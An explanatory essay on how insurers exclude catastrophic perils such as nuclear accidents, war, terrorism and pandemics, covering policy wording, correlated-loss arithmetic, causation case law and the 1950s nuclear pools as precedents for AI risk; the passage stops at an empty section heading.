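# Nuclear, War and Pandemic Exclusions in Insurance as a Precedent for Catastrophic AI

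## How insurance policies include and exclude a peril

An insurance exclusion is a policy term that removes cover for certain losses, defined by their cause or type, that the policy would otherwise cover. Most exclusions are routine. Home insurers, for example, usually refuse to pay for termite damage or wear and tear. A few exclusions concern perils (causes of loss) that could strike a very large number of policyholders in one event. Insurers began excluding nuclear accidents from ordinary policies in the 1950s and excluded war over a longer period. They added exclusions for pandemics after COVID-19 and for state-backed cyberattacks from 2022. Since 2025, insurers have also filed exclusions for artificial intelligence. The older exclusions are the nearest precedents for how private insurance might treat an AI catastrophe.

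Insurance is a contract that moves financial risk from one party to a pool of many. The policyholder pays a small, certain sum (the premium) for protection against a larger, uncertain loss. The policyholder usually also pays the first part of any loss, called the deductible, and the insurer pays the rest up to a limit.

### The parts of a policy

Most of a policy is standard wording. The declarations page gives the policyholder's name, the dates and the limits. The insuring agreement states what the insurer promises to pay for, the exclusions remove part of that coverage, and the conditions list the policyholder's duties. Endorsements are added forms that change other parts of the policy, and insurers often use them to introduce new exclusions. Some exclusions contain a write-back, which restores part of the coverage they remove. For example, an insurer might exclude damage from an explosion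 but write back damage from the fire that follows it.

Insuring agreements for property are either named-perils or all-risk. According to the Texas Department of Insurance's consumer guide *Home insurance policies*, a named-perils policy covers only the events it lists, while an all-risk policy covers any event it does not specifically exclude. Despite the name, all-risk policies in Texas usually exclude floods, earthquakes and sewer backups, and on the coast they may also exclude wind.

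A named-perils policy does not cover a new peril until someone adds it, whereas an all-risk policy covers it until someone excludes it. However, a new peril can cause one that a named-perils policy already lists. If a hacker makes a machine overheat and the factory burns, a policy that lists fire may well cover the damage, even though its drafter never thought about hackers.

Kunreuther (1998), in *Insurability Conditions and the Supply of Coverage*, calls property insurance first-party cover, because the insurer pays its own policyholder for damage to the policyholder's property. Liability insurance is third-party cover, which protects the policyholder against claims by other people. The standard liability policy for American businesses is the commercial general liability policy. Mosk, writing for the California Supreme Court in *Certain Underwriters at Lloyd's of London v. Superior Court*,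 explains that the insurer promises to defend the policyholder against suits seeking damages for harm the policy covers, and to pay any damages the policyholder becomes legally obliged to pay for such harm.

A liability policy covers the policyholder's legal responsibility for a kind of harm, and it does not list causes. Like an all-risk policy, it therefore covers a new cause of harm unless an exclusion removes it. One explosion at a chemical plant could trigger the owner's property policy, the owner's liability policy and the neighbours' property policies, and the same insurer may have sold all of them.

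### Why correlation matters

Suppose an insurer has sold 10,000 policies, each with a 1 percent chance a year of a $1 million loss. It should expect 100 losses a year, or $100 million in claims.

If the losses are independent, as house fires in different towns mostly are, the actual total will stay close to that figure. The number of losses has a variance of 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 99. Its standard deviation, the usual measure of spread around an average, is the square root of 99, which is just under 10 losses, or about $10 million. An insurer with $130 million available for claims would run short in only about two years in a thousand.

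If one event triggers every policy at once, the expected total is still $100 million a year, but the insurer has a 1 in 100 chance each year of owing $10 billion and otherwise owes nothing. The standard deviation is about $1 billion, a hundred times larger than if claims were independent. Premiums set at the expected cost would take a century to cover one loss, and the loss could come in the first year.

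Most real perils lie between these two cases. For N policies, each with probability p of a loss L, and with a correlation ρ between the losses on any two policies, the standard deviation of the total is:

L × √( N × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (N − 1) × ρ) )

Setting ρ to zero gives the $10 million above. Setting it to 0.01, a link too weak to detect by comparing two policies, gives about $100 million. When losses are independent, each extra policy makes the average cost per policy more predictable. But with ρ at 0.01, the spread per policy never falls below about $9,950, however many policies the insurer sells, which is almost as large as the expected cost of $10,000 per policy.

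Insurers have long dealt with events that cause many losses at once. Fire is normally an independent risk, Kunreuther notes, but a single fire in Oakland in 1991 damaged or destroyed about 4,000 homes, and the New York fire of 1835 put most of the city's fire insurers out of business. Rare, widespread events are also hard to price. Earthquake researchers would like records covering 100 to 500 years, because shorter records do not give a reliable average loss.

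Accumulation is the total that an insurer could owe when one event triggers many of its policies. Insurers can limit it with higher deductibles, lower limits or a wider spread of business. World Finance's *Correlated risks* gives the example of an earthquake insurer with most of its insured homes in Los Angeles, which would do better to sell across California. Kousky and Cooke write in *The Unholy Trinity* that ordinary diversification works when losses are independent and never extremely severe. Spreading business geographically does little against a peril that can strike many regions at once, such as a biological or computer virus. An exclusion cuts the exposure in every policy that carries it, whether or not the insurer's business is diversified.

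### Who writes the exclusions

Insurers write some of their own exclusions, but much of the wording comes from a few shared sources. In the United States the main one is the Insurance Services Office (ISO), formed in 1971 from dozens of state and regional bureaus and now part of the data company Verisk. Its programmes cover 29 lines of insurance in 54 jurisdictions, according to Verisk's *Your business stronger and better with ISO*. ISO is not an insurer or a party to any policy. It does not require anyone to use its forms, and Thompson (2006), in *Testimony of Mr. Kevin Thompson*, told the Senate on ISO's behalf that its by-laws forbid it to do so. Earlier in the twentieth century, by contrast, insurance cartels ran "stamping offices" to enforce common rates and forms.

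Insurance Journal's *How Do You Know If It's an ISO Policy Form?* (2024) observes that insurers who do not subscribe to ISO often use language very close or identical to ISO's. According to Thompson, one reason is that once courts have interpreted a common wording, its legal meaning is more certain than that of an exclusion an insurer drafts itself, and insurers do not have to litigate it again.

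The standard wording has also been valuable enough to litigate over. In *Hartford Fire Insurance Co et al v California et al* (1993), the U.S. Supreme Court considered an alleged boycott of one of ISO's general liability forms by American insurers and by reinsurers in America and London.

London has a looser arrangement. Lloyd's is a marketplace where many separate syndicates accept risks, and the Lloyd's Market Association (LMA) represents the firms that manage them. The LMA publishes model clauses with reference numbers. Its *Wordings* describes these clauses as purely illustrative and says members may change them, unless Lloyd's, law or regulation makes a clause mandatory. By 2021 members were changing them so freely that Powell (2021), in *Amendments to LMA Model Clauses*, told the market to stop putting the original reference number on an altered clause. In a policy from before then,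 a clause with a familiar LMA number may have altered wording, so it is still worth checking the text.

Reinsurers are the third group that shapes policy wording. They insure insurers, often through treaty reinsurance, which covers a whole book of policies under one contract. A simple treaty might pay the part of an insurer's losses from one disaster that lies between $50 million and $100 million. If the reinsurer excludes a peril from the treaty, the insurer bears all the losses from that peril on the policies it has already sold, which gives it a strong reason to exclude the peril from its own policies.

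### How an exclusion reaches the policyholder

The months after the attacks of September 11, 2001 show the sequence. Hillman (2002) described it to Congress in *Terrorism Insurance* for the General Accounting Office, the congressional audit agency. Insurers' losses from the World Trade Center were then estimated at about $50 billion, and reinsurers expected to pay about two-thirds of that.

Reinsurers were the first to exclude terrorism. No regulator directly controls their prices or terms, because the law treats reinsurance as a bargain between sophisticated parties. They could do this as soon as their treaties expired, and most expired at the start of January 2002.

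Primary insurers, which sell policies to the public, could not act as fast as reinsurers. In most American states an insurer needs the regulator's approval to change its policy forms, at least for small and medium-sized customers. ISO therefore filed a terrorism exclusion in every state, and by February 22, 2002, 45 states had approved it, which allowed insurers to use the exclusion but did not require them to. Insurers generally still had to wait for each policy's yearly renewal and give 30 to 60 days' notice. Hillman estimated that an insurer might need up to a year after losing its reinsurance to pass the exclusion on to all its customers, and it would carry the peril alone in the meantime.

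ISO's first draft of the exclusion applied to all terrorism, from the first dollar of loss. After regulators objected, ISO limited it to events that caused more than $25 million of insured damage across the industry or, for liability policies, killed or seriously injured at least 50 people. If an event met either threshold, the insurer would pay nothing, not even for the first $25 million of damage. Regulators accepted this mainly to protect insurers' solvency. Their national association calculated that 886 companies, about 44 percent of those selling commercial property and casualty cover, would be at risk if they each had to bear a $25 million loss alone.

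Five states (California, Florida, Georgia, New York and Texas) had not approved the form by then, and together they held more than 35 percent of the commercial market. That figure overstates the protection, because all five exempted large buyers from the rules on policy terms. Statutes limited exclusions more firmly. Nearly every state barred insurers from excluding particular events from workers' compensation, and about 30 required property insurers to pay for fire whatever its cause. In those 30 or so states, an insurer with a terrorism exclusion could refuse to pay for damage from a bomb's blast but still had to pay for damage from the fire it started.

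### How courts read an exclusion

When an American policyholder and insurer dispute an exclusion, the insurer must prove that it applies, and the court reads ambiguous wording against the insurer. Under a decision published by the Arkansas Judiciary, an insurer should express any exclusion in clear and unambiguous language and must then present facts that bring the loss within it. New York courts state the test more strictly. An appellate ruling there, available on FindLaw, requires an insurer that relies on an exclusion to refuse a defence to show that the wording is clear, that it has no other reasonable interpretation, and that it applies to the case.

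The second rule makes sense because the insurer drafts the policy form and most customers can change little beyond the declarations page, so the insurer bears the consequences of unclear wording.

The burden of proof moves as a case goes on. Under a named-perils policy the policyholder must first show that a listed peril caused the loss, as Haynes Boone's *A Guide to Business Interruption Insurance for the Energy Industry* explains. Under an all-risk policy the policyholder need only show a loss of the kind covered, and the insurer must then prove an excluded cause. If the exclusion has an exception, the burden can move back. In California, under the ruling by Brown (1998), in *Aydin Corp. v. First State Ins. Co*, a policyholder who relied on the "sudden and accidental" exception to a pollution exclusion had to prove that the exception applied. (Separate rules on causation decide what happens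 when a covered and an excluded cause both contribute to a loss.)

These rules make it difficult to draft an exclusion for a new peril. The insurer cannot rely on the exclusion unless it proves what caused the loss, which may be hard to do. A narrow definition may miss the event the insurer feared, while a broad one, even if it is clear enough to enforce, may remove cover that customers want and competitors will sell.

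### Silent and affirmative cover

Before September 2001, American insurers did not identify or price terrorism separately. Their general property and liability policies covered it because nothing in the wording excluded it. This is an example of silent cover, which insurers provide without choosing to or charging for it. Cover is affirmative when the policy wording names the peril as insured.

The terms became common because of cyber risk. The Prudential Regulation Authority (2017), which supervises British insurers, used "non-affirmative" for policies that do not explicitly include or exclude cyber losses. It expected insurers to reduce their unintended exposure, and suggested that they could charge for the risk and cover it explicitly, exclude it, or cap the cover.

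Lloyd's went further in a market bulletin, *Providing clarity for Lloyd's customers on coverage for cyber exposures* (Dunn, 2019), which required every policy for first-party property damage starting on or after January 1, 2020 to affirm or exclude cyber cover. The rule applied to named-perils policies as well as all-risk ones, which fits the example of the hacker and the factory fire. Lloyd's extended it to liability and treaty reinsurance in stages, the last in July 2021 (Lloyd's, 2022). Where local law prevented a change of wording, managing agents had to count the policy as affirmative cover when they calculated their exposure.

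Coverage lawyers now speak of "silent AI" in the same sense. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) gives the example of a miscalibrated AI vision system that passes an entire defective production run, leading to thousands of identical claims instead of one bad unit. A general liability policy that does not mention AI could have to cover all of them, even though its premium did not account for the risk.

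### Three meanings of "not covered"

People say that insurance does not cover a peril when they mean any of three quite different things.

When people call a peril uninsurable, they sometimes mean only that standard policies exclude it. American homeowners' policies exclude earthquake and flood, yet a homeowner can usually add earthquake cover for an extra premium and buy flood cover from a federal programme. An exclusion in a standard policy therefore doesn't show whether cover is available elsewhere.

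Insurers may also cover a peril separately, with its own price and limit. The market for this separate cover can be much smaller than the one it replaces. Hillman reported that a property company's $1 billion policy, which included terrorism, expired in October 2001. The company then found one insurer willing to quote for terrorism alone, for at most $25 million. A prospective buyer of a building found the full $300 million of terrorism cover it needed, but the premium was $6 million. The buyer had budgeted $750,000 for all insurance on the building, which brought in $75 million a year in rent, and the purchase fell through.

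Last, there are perils that nobody will insure. A contractor planning a 30-storey apartment building in New York told Hillman's team that no insurer would sell it terrorism cover at any price, and that its bank would not lend without that cover. The team could not independently verify each such account, though different firms gave consistent reasons. All of these cases come from the same few months and concern the same peril. The wording of an exclusion does not show which meaning applies, so one has to check what insurers are selling at the time, and at what price.

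## How courts treat losses with both a covered and an excluded cause

Many insured losses have more than one cause. A hurricane's wind may tear off a roof before its floodwater damages the same house, and most home policies cover wind damage but exclude flood damage. Courts use causation rules to decide what the insurer owes when a covered and an excluded cause both contribute to the damage. Two insurers that define flood identically can therefore owe different amounts, depending on the policy wording that links the flood to the loss and on which jurisdiction's law governs the policy.

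### Proximate cause

In English law an insurer is normally liable only for losses that a covered peril proximately caused. The Marine Insurance Act 1906 sets out this rule, which applies "unless the policy otherwise provides", and courts also use it for other kinds of insurance. Lord Hamblen and Lord Leggatt traced the history of proximate cause in the UK Supreme Court's *Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd and others* (2021). Francis Bacon wrote in 1596 that the law looks to the immediate cause, because following "the causes of causes" would never end. During the 19th century judges moved towards looking for the efficient cause, the one that really brought about the loss. They kept the word "proximate", although it no longer means nearest in time.

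The leading case is *Leyland Shipping Co Ltd v Norwich Union Fire Insurance Society Ltd*, which the House of Lords decided in 1918. A German submarine torpedoed a ship 25 miles from Le Havre, and tugs helped her into the harbour. A gale then bumped her against the quay. The harbour authorities feared that she would block the quay and ordered her to a berth inside the outer breakwater, where she touched the bottom at each ebb tide. After two days there, her bulkheads gave way and she sank.

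The ship's policy covered perils of the sea but excluded the consequences of hostilities. The House of Lords decided that the torpedo was the proximate cause, so the insurer owed nothing. Lord Shaw reasoned that a cause can remain the effective one even when other causes arise after it.

The Supreme Court has since set out the test in more detail. A court first asks whether a covered or an excluded peril played any part in the loss, and then whether that peril made the loss inevitable in the ordinary course of events. What people do afterwards does not usually break the causal connection unless it is wholly unreasonable or erratic. In the Leyland case, nothing that happened in the harbour was abnormal enough to displace the torpedo as the cause of the loss.

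The same reasoning can help a policyholder. In *Reischer v Borwick* (1894), a policy covered collisions but not perils of the sea. The insured ship hit a floating object and sprang a leak. The crew plugged the leak, but the motion of the water reopened it while a tug was towing the ship. The Court of Appeal held that the collision had caused the loss of the ship, so the insurer had to pay.

### The Wayne Tank rule

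Sometimes a court finds two proximate causes of roughly equal weight. If the policy covers one and does not mention the other, the insurer pays. This happened in *The Miss Jay Jay* (1987), where a yacht was damaged because of rough seas, which the policy covered, and design defects, which it neither covered nor excluded.

The result changes if the policy excludes the other cause. The leading case is *Wayne Tank & Pump Co. Ltd. v. Employers' Liability Assurance Corporation Ltd* (Lloyd's Law Reports, 1972). Wayne Tank had installed equipment at a plasticine mill to store and pump stearine, a waxy substance. Heating tape around a plastic pipe was meant to keep the stearine liquid. An employee switched on the current and left the untested equipment running overnight. The pipe could not withstand the heat, and fire destroyed the mill.

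In *Wayne Tank and Pump Company Ltd v Employers Liability Assurance Corporation Ltd* (decided 1973, reported 1974), the Court of Appeal ruled for the insurer. The liability policy covered negligence by Wayne Tank's employee but excluded damage caused by the nature of goods the company had supplied. Lord Justice Roskill stated the rule that a policy does not pay if two causes operate at the same time and it expressly excludes one of them. An exclusion is meant to free the insurer from a loss it would otherwise have to cover, so a policyholder cannot defeat it by showing that the loss would otherwise be covered.

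The Supreme Court stated the rule more cautiously, saying that the exclusion "will generally prevail" but that the answer always depends on the policy's wording.

An exclusion can therefore matter even in a named-perils policy that never listed the excluded peril as covered. In the earlier example of the hacker and the factory fire, the insurer pays if the policy covers fire and does not mention hacking, even if the hack was an equal cause of the loss. If the policy also excludes hacking, the insurer generally does not pay.

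### A wartime bomb in Exeter

In spring 1942 the Luftwaffe dropped a 1,000 kg bomb on farmland outside Exeter, but it did not explode. Contractors dug it up on February 26, 2021, about 200 metres from university halls of residence built around 2012. An army disposal team decided it could not safely take the bomb through built-up areas. Steaming out the explosive would probably have taken days, and the equipment for it was out of service. The team packed 400 tonnes of sand around the bomb and tried to blow open its casing without setting off the explosive inside, but the whole bomb detonated and damaged the halls.

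The university claimed for the damage and for business interruption while it rehoused students. Allianz refused to pay because the policy excluded loss "occasioned by war". The dispute reached the Court of Appeal in *The University of Exeter v Allianz Insurance PLC* (2023), where Lord Justice Coulson gave the main judgment.

The university argued that the insurer and policyholder could not have meant to exclude damage from wars that had ended long ago. Its barrister gave the example of a spear left over from the Battle of Hastings. He also argued that the war exclusion should apply only to direct causes, because it lacked the phrase "directly or indirectly caused", which other parts of the policy used.

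These arguments lost most of their force because the university accepted that "occasioned by" called for the ordinary proximate cause test, that dropping the bomb was an act of war, and that the exclusion did not automatically lapse when the war ended. Coulson then saw no principled cut-off, because if four years was not too long, he saw no reason why forty would be.

The university also argued, on causation, that the bomb had lain undisturbed for almost 80 years and that the decision to detonate it was what changed the situation. Coulson replied that the bomb was as powerful as ever and that the disposal team had no sensible alternative to detonating it. He also rejected the idea that a buried bomb was the normal state of the site, because before 1942 the site had been farmland with no explosives in it.

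The university's stronger argument was that dropping the bomb had not made the damage inevitable. The bomb might have exploded on landing, decades before anyone built the halls, or the disposal team might have made it safe. Coulson saw some merit in this, but Allianz did not need to show that the bombing was the only proximate cause. The bombing and the detonation together made the damage inevitable in the ordinary course of events, and neither would have caused it alone. He treated them as concurrent causes of roughly equal weight, so the exclusion prevailed under the Wayne Tank rule and the university lost.

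The trial judge had gone further and found that dropping the bomb was the sole proximate cause, partly by disregarding the detonation. Coulson doubted this approach, because disregarding one of two competing causes will always leave the other as the sole cause.

The decision is limited authority on old wars. Coulson noted that nobody had argued about whether "war" could include one that ended before the policy began and before the halls existed. The parties also had not argued about whether it mattered that the explosion resulted from an attempt to prevent damage. Another policyholder could still raise both points.

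### Thousands of equal causes

The COVID-19 cases were harder, because thousands of separate events had combined to cause each loss. In *FCA v Arch*, the UK's financial regulator asked the courts to interpret a sample of business interruption policies. Some of these policies covered losses from a notifiable disease (one that doctors must report to the authorities) within a set distance of the business, often 25 miles. The Supreme Court held that each person's illness was a separate event under these clauses, and that the clauses covered only illnesses within that distance.

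But the government had closed businesses because of infections across the whole country. A particular restaurant would probably have had to close even if there had been no cases within 25 miles of it. The insurers therefore relied on the "but for" test, under which one event cannot cause another that would have happened without it.

The court agreed that the "but for" test gives the right answer in the vast majority of cases. Its usual weakness is that it counts too many things as causes. If a ship sinks with its cargo, the cargo would not have been lost but for the decision to build the ship, yet nobody would call that decision the proximate cause.

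Less often, the test leaves out real causes. Suppose two hunters shoot a hiker at the same moment and either bullet would have been fatal. The test implies that neither hunter caused the death. Or suppose 20 people push a bus over a cliff when 13 or 14 would have been enough. No single push was necessary or sufficient, but it would be absurd to conclude that nobody caused the bus to fall.

In insurance, whether one contribution among thousands counts as a cause depends on what the policy was meant to cover. The court reasoned that the insurer and policyholder would both have known that an infectious disease could spread widely and that the authorities would respond to the outbreak as a whole. Under a "but for" test, cases outside the area specified in the policy could prevent cover for cases inside it. That would give insurers much the same protection as an exclusion for disease elsewhere,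 which they had not included in the policy.

One insurer, QBE, proposed comparing all the cases inside the circle with all those outside. The court found this unworkable because the policies did not specify whether the local share had to be 50 percent, 30 percent or some other figure. Under QBE's approach, a business could also lose its cover merely because more people fell ill elsewhere. The court instead treated every case that had occurred by the date of the government's action as a separate and equally effective cause. A policyholder had to prove that at least one of the cases the government was responding to was inside the circle.

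The Court of Appeal reached the same result in *London International Exhibition Centre PLC v Allianz Insurance PLC* (2024) for policies that covered disease only "at the premises". The claimants included the ExCeL exhibition centre in London, a hairdresser, two gyms and several restaurants. Their insurers argued that these clauses were about local problems, since they also covered vermin, bad drains and murder on the premises. They said the policies therefore applied only if the authorities were responding to disease at the particular building.

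The judges thought the other perils helped little, because diseases such as cholera, plague and SARS rarely stay in one building. They considered a street of 20 restaurants, all with infections, where the council knows about only ten but closes all 20. They thought it would be surprising if insurers had to pay only the ten restaurants with known infections. The trial judge had used the example of Mario, who catches COVID-19 in his restaurant. Costas, who owns the restaurant next door, could rely on Mario's illness under a policy covering disease within one mile, but on the insurers' argument Mario could not rely on it to claim for the closure of his own restaurant.

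The court agreed with much of the trial judge's reasoning from *Arch*, but based its decision on the wording and context of the "at the premises" clauses. On December 20, 2024, the Supreme Court refused Allianz permission to appeal, as Irwin Mitchell's *Business Interruption Insurance* (2024) reported. Stewarts, the exhibition centre's solicitors, wrote in *Supreme Court refuses insurers permission to appeal in ATP test case* that the Supreme Court found no arguable point of law.

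Policyholders won these cases because their policies did not exclude the other infections. If a policy does contain a relevant exclusion, the same reasoning can help the insurer, because an excluded event may count as a proximate cause even if it could not have caused the loss alone. Coulson relied on *Arch* for this point in the Exeter case. In *Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd v FCA and others*, Fenchurch Law, which acted for the university, classes the decision as both "Good" and "Ugly" for policyholders.

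### The American approach

American insurance law varies by state, and California's differs widely from the Wayne Tank rule. In *State Farm v. Partridge* (1973), a man had filed down the trigger mechanism of his pistol so that it fired at a light touch. He later drove off-road while hunting rabbits, with the gun in his hand. The vehicle hit a bump, the gun went off, and the bullet paralysed a passenger.

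The homeowner's policy covered the insured's liability for negligence but excluded injuries arising out of the use of a motor vehicle. The California Supreme Court held that the insurer had to pay because filing the gun's trigger was negligent in itself and had nothing to do with driving, so it was an independent, covered cause. An English court that found both causes proximate would generally have applied the exclusion.

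Property owners then began using the same argument. In *Safeco v. Guyton* (1982), floodwater had damaged homes insured under policies that excluded flood. The owners blamed poor maintenance of flood-control structures, which the policies did not exclude, and a federal appeals court applying California law accepted that the policies could therefore cover the loss. This was a serious problem for property insurers, because negligence contributes to many floods and landslides, and an all-risk policy covers negligence unless an exclusion applies.

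In *Garvey v. State Farm* (1989), the California Supreme Court confined the *Partridge* approach to liability insurance. For property insurance, it held that coverage depends on the efficient proximate cause, which it defined as the predominant cause of the loss. The Garveys' house extension had started to pull away from the rest of the building. Their all-risk policy excluded earth movement but, as the case reached the court, covered negligent construction. State Farm would have to pay only if a jury found that negligent construction, rather than earth movement, was the predominant cause.

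Many other states use some version of the efficient proximate cause test for property losses, though some courts look for the cause that set the others in motion. Under either version, the court must choose a single cause, whereas the Wayne Tank rule lets the insurer rely on an excluded cause that carries as much weight as the covered one.

### Anti-concurrent causation clauses

In the 1980s, insurers responded to the early California decisions by adding anti-concurrent causation clauses, which exclude a loss if an excluded peril contributed to it, whatever else caused it. The 1957 nuclear wording for fire policies had already excluded nuclear losses even when a covered peril contributed to them.

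A common ISO version comes before a list of exclusions. Each phrase has a separate job:

- "caused directly or indirectly by" means that the excluded peril need not be the proximate cause. A remote connection may be enough.
- "regardless of any other cause or event" stops the policyholder from relying on a covered peril that was also involved.
- "that contributes" sets no minimum share, so the covered peril could in principle be responsible for most of the damage.
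- "concurrently or in any sequence" applies the exclusion whether the covered peril acted before, during or after the excluded one.

Courts had to apply this wording after Hurricane Katrina struck in 2005. On the Mississippi coast, strong winds and a storm surge hit the same houses, and many owners had wind cover but no flood insurance. Paul and Julie Leonard's home in Pascagoula had modest wind damage, while the surge flooded its ground floor. Nationwide paid them about $1,661 for the wind damage. The trial judge awarded them roughly $1,228 more, and he thought the anti-concurrent clause was ambiguous.

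In *Leonard v. Nationwide* (2007), the federal Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit upheld the award but disagreed about the clause, which it found clear and enforceable under Mississippi law. Nationwide still had to pay for damage that wind alone had caused, such as a roof blown off before the water arrived, but not for damage that wind and water had caused together.

The Fifth Circuit was predicting what Mississippi's own courts would decide. The Mississippi Supreme Court read a similar clause more narrowly in *Corban v. USAA* (2009). The court held that a homeowner's right to payment arises as soon as a covered peril causes a loss, and that a later flood cannot take that right away. If wind destroyed a roof at 8 a.m. and the surge swept away the house at 11 a.m., the insurer still owed for the roof. The clause applied only where wind and water acted together to cause the same damage,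 so it excluded much less than a literal reading of "in any sequence" would suggest.

Most state courts that have considered these clauses enforce them, usually because insurers and policyholders are free to set their own rule on causation. In *Kane v. Royal Insurance* (1989), for example, a dam failed and flooded Estes Park. The Colorado Supreme Court applied the flood exclusion even though the property owners blamed negligence at the dam.

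Four states are well known for refusing to let insurers contract out of the efficient proximate cause rule, for different reasons:

- California relies on its Insurance Code, which makes the insurer liable when a covered peril is the proximate cause, even if an excluded peril was a remote cause.
- North Dakota has similar statutes, and its Supreme Court held in *Western National v. University of North Dakota* (2002) that a policy cannot override them.
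- Washington relies on a rule made by its courts. In *Safeco v. Hirschmann* (1989), its Supreme Court refused to let an insurer avoid that rule by redrafting its exclusion.
- West Virginia looks to what policyholders can reasonably expect. In *Murray v. State Farm* (1998), which concerned rocks that fell onto homes from an old quarry wall, its highest court held that the clause could not defeat cover when a covered peril was the efficient proximate cause.

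Even in these states, insurers can exclude some losses with more than one cause. In *Julian v. Hartford* (2005), heavy rain had set off a landslide, and the California Supreme Court upheld an exclusion for weather that combined with another excluded peril. Washington protects the policyholder when a covered peril starts the chain of events, but insurers can still exclude losses that begin with an excluded peril.

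### One loss under four wordings

Suppose a hurricane causes $200,000 of damage to a house. Wind tears off part of the roof, which costs $60,000 to repair. Wind and water together then knock down a wall worth $40,000. Neither would have done so alone, but engineers agree that the wind did most of the damage to the wall. The surge later ruins the ground floor, at a cost of $100,000.

The owner's all-risk policy covers wind and excludes flood, including storm surge. Under all four wordings below, the insurer should pay for the roof but not the ground floor. Only the wall is in doubt, so the insurer owes either $60,000 or $100,000 before the deductible.

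The UK Supreme Court saw little point in drawing fine distinctions between phrases such as "arising from" and "as a result of", though it accepted that "directly or indirectly" may allow a looser causal link. American courts often read "arising out of" broadly, especially in liability policies. The table shows the likely results, but a court could decide differently based on a particular policy's wording.

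| Wording that links the loss to flood | England | States that enforce anti-concurrent clauses | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| "caused by" | $100,000 if wind was the only proximate cause; $60,000 if flood was one too | Usually $100,000, because wind was the predominant cause | $100,000 |
| "arising out of" | Usually the same as "caused by" | Courts differ; a broad reading gives $60,000 | $100,000 |
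| "directly or indirectly" | Probably $60,000, because a looser link may be enough | Courts differ; many would give $60,000 | $100,000 |
| Full anti-concurrent causation clause | $60,000 | $60,000 | $100,000, because wind was the predominant cause |

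## Nuclear hazard clauses since the 1950s

A nuclear hazard clause excludes losses from nuclear reaction, radiation and radioactive contamination. American insurers began adding one to fire policies in 1957 and to liability policies in March 1958, before any private reactor accident had cost them money. Over the same few years they formed pools to sell nuclear cover separately, and Congress capped total liability for a nuclear accident.

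### The demand for nuclear cover

Insurers were already discussing atomic damage in the 1940s. *Pertinent Point* (1949), an item in New Zealand's Otago Daily Times that March, relayed a Financial Times report that French companies were excluding atomic damage from their policies. American underwriters reportedly wanted to exclude it from marine policies at least, while the British market showed no sign of excluding it.

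The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed private American companies to operate nuclear plants. Underwriters soon received serious inquiries about liability limits of $50 million to $100 million, Butler recalled in *Liability Insurance for the Nuclear Energy Hazard*, a paper in the Casualty Actuarial Society's 1959 *Proceedings*. A $10 million limit was then "a major operation", and Butler guessed that all insurers in America and abroad could together have offered at most $20 million for any one risk.

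The Atomic Energy Commission, the federal agency that licensed reactors, appointed a study group of leading insurers. The group visited government installations and decided that only pools could meet the demand for coverage. Insurers formed three pools in 1956. Stock companies, which are owned by shareholders, set up one for liability and another for property. Mutual companies, which are owned by their policyholders, set up one for both.

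The stock companies' liability pool wrote to every stock insurer that a trade directory listed as selling liability cover, and asked each to commit at least $25,000 per risk. It could soon offer $46.5 million on one reactor, and the mutual pool added $13.5 million, for a total of $60 million. That was three times Butler's estimate of the whole earlier market. The property pools could offer another $60 million. McClure pointed out in *A Review of Nuclear Energy Insurance* (1968) that a single accident might therefore cost the industry $120 million.

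In earlier American pools, insurers had handed over only the risks they did not want to keep, and those pools had lost money. Members of the new liability pools therefore could not choose which reactors to share, and they insured high-hazard nuclear sites in the United States only through the pools.

### Why the pools needed exclusions

Suppose an insurer has promised $1 million to the pool for a particular reactor. It has also sold ordinary liability policies, each for $1 million, to the company that made the reactor's valves, the firm that designed the building and the haulier that delivers the fuel. Without exclusions, one accident could cost it $4 million. Its reinsurer would be worse off, owing a share of the pool's loss and a share of many insurers' losses on ordinary policies.

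Butler called this "doubling up", and it explains much of the design. Pool members put nuclear exclusions in their ordinary policies and accepted matching exclusions in their reinsurance treaties. Reinsurers around the world then knew that losses from a reactor accident would reach them mainly through the pools, so they could commit money to the pools directly. They supplied about 30 percent of the liability capacity in 1959. By 1968 the American pools had support from reinsurers as far away as Argentina, India and Japan.

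Insurers outside the pools also had little choice but to adopt the exclusion, because reinsurers began inserting it in all their treaties as soon as the primary insurers acted. Terrorism exclusions spread in 2002 under the same pressure from reinsurers.

The pools applied the same caution to their own policies. In an ordinary liability policy, the limit renews every year and often applies to each accident separately, but a pool policy had no expiry date and a single limit for its whole life. That limit also had to cover the cost of investigating and defending claims. After a loss, the pool could decide whether to restore it. Radiation injuries may appear years after exposure, and the pools feared that courts would count one slow leak as several accidents and make them pay the limit several times.

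European insurers wanted similar terms. *From lobbyists to backstage diplomats* (Kyrtsis and Rentetzi, 2021) describes their campaign in the late 1950s for a single limit per installation, with the state liable for the rest. Governments preferred a limit per incident, because under the insurers' plan one accident could use up a reactor's insurance and leave the state to pay more of the cost of the next. The insurers' proposal failed at the Organization for European Economic Cooperation, but the International Atomic Energy Agency included a version of it in a draft convention.

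### The Brookhaven report and the Price-Anderson Act

Nobody knew whether $60 million would be enough. In March 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission published a study of major reactor accidents, written largely by staff at Brookhaven National Laboratory. For the complete meltdown of a large reactor, the estimates ranged from no casualties to 3,400 deaths and 43,000 injuries, with property damage of about $500,000 to $7 billion. Some of the experts consulted thought the likelihood too uncertain to express in numbers. Others shared that doubt but suggested odds of between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion per year for each large reactor.

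At the top of that range, the liability pools' $60 million would have paid for less than 1 percent of the property damage. According to Butler, the industry had objected only to government competition below the limit of available insurance, and never to the government covering losses above it.

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in September 1957. The operator of a large reactor had to show that it could pay claims up to the most that private insurers would cover, then $60 million. The government promised up to $500 million more. Nobody owed anything above $560 million, and if claims exceeded that sum, a court would divide the money among the victims.

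The act also channelled the cost of claims to the operator's insurance and the government's indemnity above it. These had to cover the operator and anyone else who might be liable, including designers, suppliers and strangers. Butler gave the example of the owner of an aircraft that crashed into a reactor. A supplier could still be legally liable, but the operator's policy would pay on the supplier's behalf. From 1966 the pools and the government also agreed to give up certain legal defences, including lack of fault, after an accident serious enough for the commission to declare it an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence".

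Insurers soon complained that the government was requiring too little insurance. The commission's temporary rule required $150 of cover for each thermal kilowatt of reactor capacity, and at least $250,000 in total. Most private reactors at the time were small research units, and Butler wrote that their operators needed about as much insurance as many people carried on their cars. He thought the pools might have disbanded if they had not already made commitments to Congress about the larger reactors to come.

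### The property clause and its write-back

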